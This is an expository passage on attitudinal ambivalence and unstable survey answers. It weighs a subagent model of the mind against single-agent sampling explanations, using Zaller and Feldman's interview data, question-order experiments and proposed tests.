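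Suppose 80% of a woman's considerations favour a policy and 20% oppose it. If she bases her answer in each of two interviews on the one consideration that comes to mind, her answers match 68% of the time. If three come to mind and she goes with the majority, her answers match 81% of the time. If her considerations are evenly split, her answers match only half the time, however many she recalls. The model therefore predicts, as a subagent model does, that ambivalent people will give less stable answers.

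Ambivalence also explains why earlier questions affect later answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters, but 73% did when an interviewer had first asked them whether Russia should admit American reporters. A 1989 study by Tourangeau and colleagues found that earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they considered very important, and not at all among others. The people whose answers shifted were probably not neutral, since they considered the issue very important. But the earlier questions could have either strengthened one of a person's subagents or reminded a single, unified agent of a consideration.

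Zaller and Feldman tested their model with a survey about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. They interviewed 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. Half of the participants answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half discussed the issue before answering. Coders classified each remark as liberal, conservative or neither, and the researchers measured how consistently each person's remarks over both interviews favoured one side. The table gives the range across the three issues.

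| Remarks over both interviews | Same answer twice, explained afterwards | Same answer twice, discussed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 50–59% | 54–63% |
| Mostly mixed | 70–80% | 68–83% |
| Mostly on one side | 77–80% | 73–84% |
| All on one side | 87–96% | 73–88% |

These figures fit the model, but they exaggerate how well ambivalence predicts change. People who explain a new answer will give reasons for it, so a change of answer can itself make their remarks inconsistent. When Zaller and Feldman measured consistency within a single interview, it barely predicted whether people would change their answer.

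Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Neither interview showed any sign of conflict. This looks like two subagents, each in charge for a whole interview. Independent sampling explains it less well, because people made about three or four remarks on each issue, and remarks drawn from a mixed set of considerations should often have pointed in both directions. Zaller and Feldman suggest that once the teacher saw the question as being about schools or about big government, it was hard to think of the other side. A single agent who interpreted an ambiguous question in two ways would also give these answers.

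The model predicts that extra thought makes people answer more consistently, because they recall more considerations, but people who discussed the issue before answering were not more consistent. In eight of nine comparisons, their answers in the two interviews correlated less closely than those of people who explained themselves afterwards. The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the second group could say they had no interest in the issue, which removed some people with weak opinions from that group. Other experiments suggest that giving reasons makes people overlook their feelings, so the discussion may have brought an unrepresentative set of considerations to mind.

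An interviewer could test the ambiguous-question explanation by mentioning both schools and the size of government each time. If the teacher had been overlooking one of them, the answers should become more stable, whereas they could keep changing if subagents were taking turns. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) compared questions that suggested ways of thinking about an issue with versions that didn't. He found only modest support for the idea that the suggestions made answers more stable.

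Repeated ratings on a scale would be another test. If two opposed subagents take turns, a person's ratings should cluster near two extremes. If she instead averages four considerations from a large, evenly split store, all four will favor the same side one time in eight and they will cancel out three times in eight, so many of her ratings should fall in the middle. The two models make the same prediction only if a single consideration comes to mind each time.

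### Where a feeling of conflict comes from

People can feel torn for reasons other than conflicting evaluations. Luttrell and colleagues cite studies in which people felt more conflicted because they faced a decision soon, expected to hear opposing arguments, wished they had a different attitude or knew that people they valued disagreed with them. If a woman feels torn about abortion because her parents disagree with her, we can explain her feeling without positing a subagent that takes their side. Among the Florida voters, the correlation between having mixed feelings and feeling torn was only 0.46.

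Ambivalence also tends to occur with other features of weak attitudes. More ambivalent voters were less certain (a correlation of −0.34), and people who know less about politics give less stable answers. Researchers who find more change among ambivalent people therefore also have to measure knowledge, certainty and the importance of the issue. Even then, the changes might come from a single agent who has not finished thinking.

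*The experience of recurring ambivalence and its relation to effortful problem-focused coping* (2026) reports that people make more effort to deal with ambivalence when they expect it to recur. A subagent model could explain this, since subagents would have more reason to bargain if they expected the same dispute again. But a single agent would also have more reason to think the problem through.

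None of these studies tested whether ambivalent people also make cyclical choices or respond more strongly to decoys. Researchers could ask participants in repeated-choice experiments to rate the good and the bad in each option separately. If subagents taking turns cause the changes in preference, people should waver most between options they rate as both very good and very bad, even when comparing pairs of options that are equally close in net value.
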